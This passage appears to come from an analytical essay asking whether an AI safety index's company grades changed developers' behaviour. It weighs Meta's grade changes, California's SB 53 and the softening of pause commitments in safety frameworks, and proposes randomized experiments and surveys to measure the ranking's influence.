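Meta's score rose by 0.22 points between December and July, to 1.32. Mean reversion is a poor explanation, because the average of the eight companies graded both times fell from 1.56 to 1.39. If the scores had a reliability of 0.7 and Meta's conduct had not changed relative to the others, Meta would have scored about 1.07. The quarter-point difference could still be noise, since DeepSeek's score has twice moved by more than half a point.

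The six domain grades show where Meta gained.

| Domain | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D | D+ |
| Current harms | D+ | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | C- |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | D+ |
| Information sharing | D- | D+ |

Meta got more credit for its documents and disclosures but less for how its products affected people. Its biggest gain was in information sharing, where answering the survey is one of the ten indicators. It also improved on safety frameworks after publishing a new one on 7 April 2026. Its grade for current harms fell, partly because that domain now includes safety incidents and one reviewer pointed to a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

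The new framework came four months after the D, so the grade could have prompted it. It also covers some of what the institute had asked for, such as clearer ways of assessing risk. But Meta had other reasons to write it, since SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Meta's survey answers describe a planned system for staff to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". That wording comes from SB 53, so Meta's lawyers were evidently working from the statute.

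The reviewers mention a change in Meta's leadership as another possible cause, noting that the company's attitude to the risks of advanced AI shifted afterwards. The new managers might have taken safety more seriously even without a grade, or a poor grade might have helped them win an argument inside the company.

The other four low scorers provide a rough comparison group. They also had grades of D or D- in December, and all four scored lower in July, by about a third of a point on average. If a D were enough to make a company improve, more of them should have risen. Meta has new leaders, unlike the other four, and is headquartered in California, unlike the three Chinese companies among them. Those differences are more promising explanations for Meta's improvement than its grade.

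### Fuller frameworks and weaker promises

The same comparison gives some reason to doubt that the index's grades were the main reason companies published safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published and updated frameworks, and the institute links the recent updates to approaching legal deadlines. All five are American companies that SB 53 covers. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no public framework. The three Chinese companies had already received grades from the index, so if the grades were the main cause, at least one of them might have published a framework.

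This pattern favours the law over the ranking as the explanation, but not conclusively. Several of the American companies had frameworks before SB 53 existed, and Chinese companies may care less about an American non-profit's opinion. European law doesn't explain everything either, since Mistral signed the EU's code and still has no framework. Meta publicly refused to sign the code in 2025, so California's law is the likelier influence on it.

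Anthropic's documents show the law's influence most clearly. The company now has two frameworks. The one written for compliance defines the risks it covers partly as incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, which closely follows the definition in SB 53. In the other, a voluntary policy, Anthropic used to promise to pause development unilaterally if a model became too dangerous. It has replaced that promise with a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

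OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such promises, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's current framework, introduced in April 2025, lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar safeguards. The institute had given OpenAI a D+ before then, and raised the grade to a C three months after the framework came out.

All four companies therefore retreated while the index was grading them. The index might have slowed the retreat, since nobody knows what the companies would have done without it. But it didn't prevent the retreat, and the grades suggest one reason why.

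| Company | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework went up in the same edition that criticised the company for dropping its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But reviewers can weight the indicators as they choose, and they also credited the framework's detail and its plans for outside review. A manager at Anthropic who looked only at the grades would conclude that the company had not been penalised for dropping the promise.

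A ranker who wants to protect a particular promise could announce a fixed deduction for breaking it. The deduction would have to apply to the overall score, because taking a full point off Anthropic's grade for its framework would lower its overall score only from 2.66 to 2.49, which is still a C+.

The law may have encouraged the retreat. California can now fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a strict promise to pause risks a fine as well as embarrassment, and lawyers have a reason to soften it. The law can't explain OpenAI's change, which came before California passed it, and competition between developers is at least as good an explanation for the other changes.

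Together, these changes follow the pattern that Chatterji and Toffel found among polluters and that also appeared in the governance reforms after MSCI's downgrades. Developers answered surveys and published policies, which takes little effort, and backed away from the promise that could have been the most burdensome. This pattern fits a ranking with a little influence, but it would look much the same if the ranking had none, because companies take easy steps more readily than hard ones whatever the reason.

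### Finding out which channel works

A ranker can learn more by planning the test before publishing the next edition. The simplest experiment is to tell a randomly chosen group of companies their grades in advance, along with a change that would improve each grade. If these companies make the change more often than the others, the notice probably helped.

Nine companies are too few for this test to work well. Suppose the ranker notifies four of them, and four companies later make the change, including three that were notified. A result at least that favourable would happen by chance one time in six.

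Randomizing requests would be better than randomizing companies. Suppose the ranker lists eight missing practices at each of the nine companies and privately raises four, chosen at random, with each company. That gives 36 practices that were raised and 36 that were not. If companies adopt 12 of the first group and 3 of the second, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The practices need to be fairly separate, because a company that sets up an anonymous hotline will probably write a whistleblowing policy too.

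The notices could also test which route influences developers. The ranker could tell the company that it will send some findings to fund managers and others to purchasing departments or job boards, again assigning practices at random. If developers fix the problems that will be reported to job boards and ignore the rest, they probably fear losing recruits more than losing investors. The ranker would have to send the findings as promised, and would need several editions of the ranking to collect enough cases.

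A ranker can test how audiences respond to its findings by staggering its mailings to them. It can still publish everything at once, since holding back safety findings from the public would be hard to justify. For example, it could choose 400 purchasing departments, send a short briefing to a random 200 in July, ask all 400 in December whether they had questioned a developer about safety, and brief the other 200 in January. The same method would work with fund managers or university careers offices. An experiment on audiences can give a much clearer answer than one on developers, because there are thousands of buyers and applicants but only a handful of frontier developers.

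Surveys of buyers and applicants can supply the missing numbers in the leverage condition. The interviewer should ask why people chose or rejected a developer before mentioning the ranking, because hearing about a safety grade may make people feel they ought to have cared about it. Suppose 100 of 500 applicants had seen and trusted the grade, and 5 of those 100 turned down an offer because of it. Then p is 0.2 and s is 0.05. With so few cases, the true value of s could be from about 0.02 to 0.11, so the ranker should plan a larger survey or repeat it every year.

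These methods show whether an audience acted, but only people inside a company know whether its managers noticed. Interviews with former employees could test Max Tegmark's claim to Axios that the survey affects companies' internal discussions. An interviewer might ask who brought up the grade, at what kind of meeting, whose reaction the managers worried about, and what they decided. Independent accounts of the same meeting from two people would be much better evidence than one person's account.

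Former staff are a biased sample, because people who left over safety may remember the arguments about safety best. Some also can't speak freely. The institute's reviewers report that Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement, so silence from Meta's former staff doesn't show that nobody there discussed the D grade.
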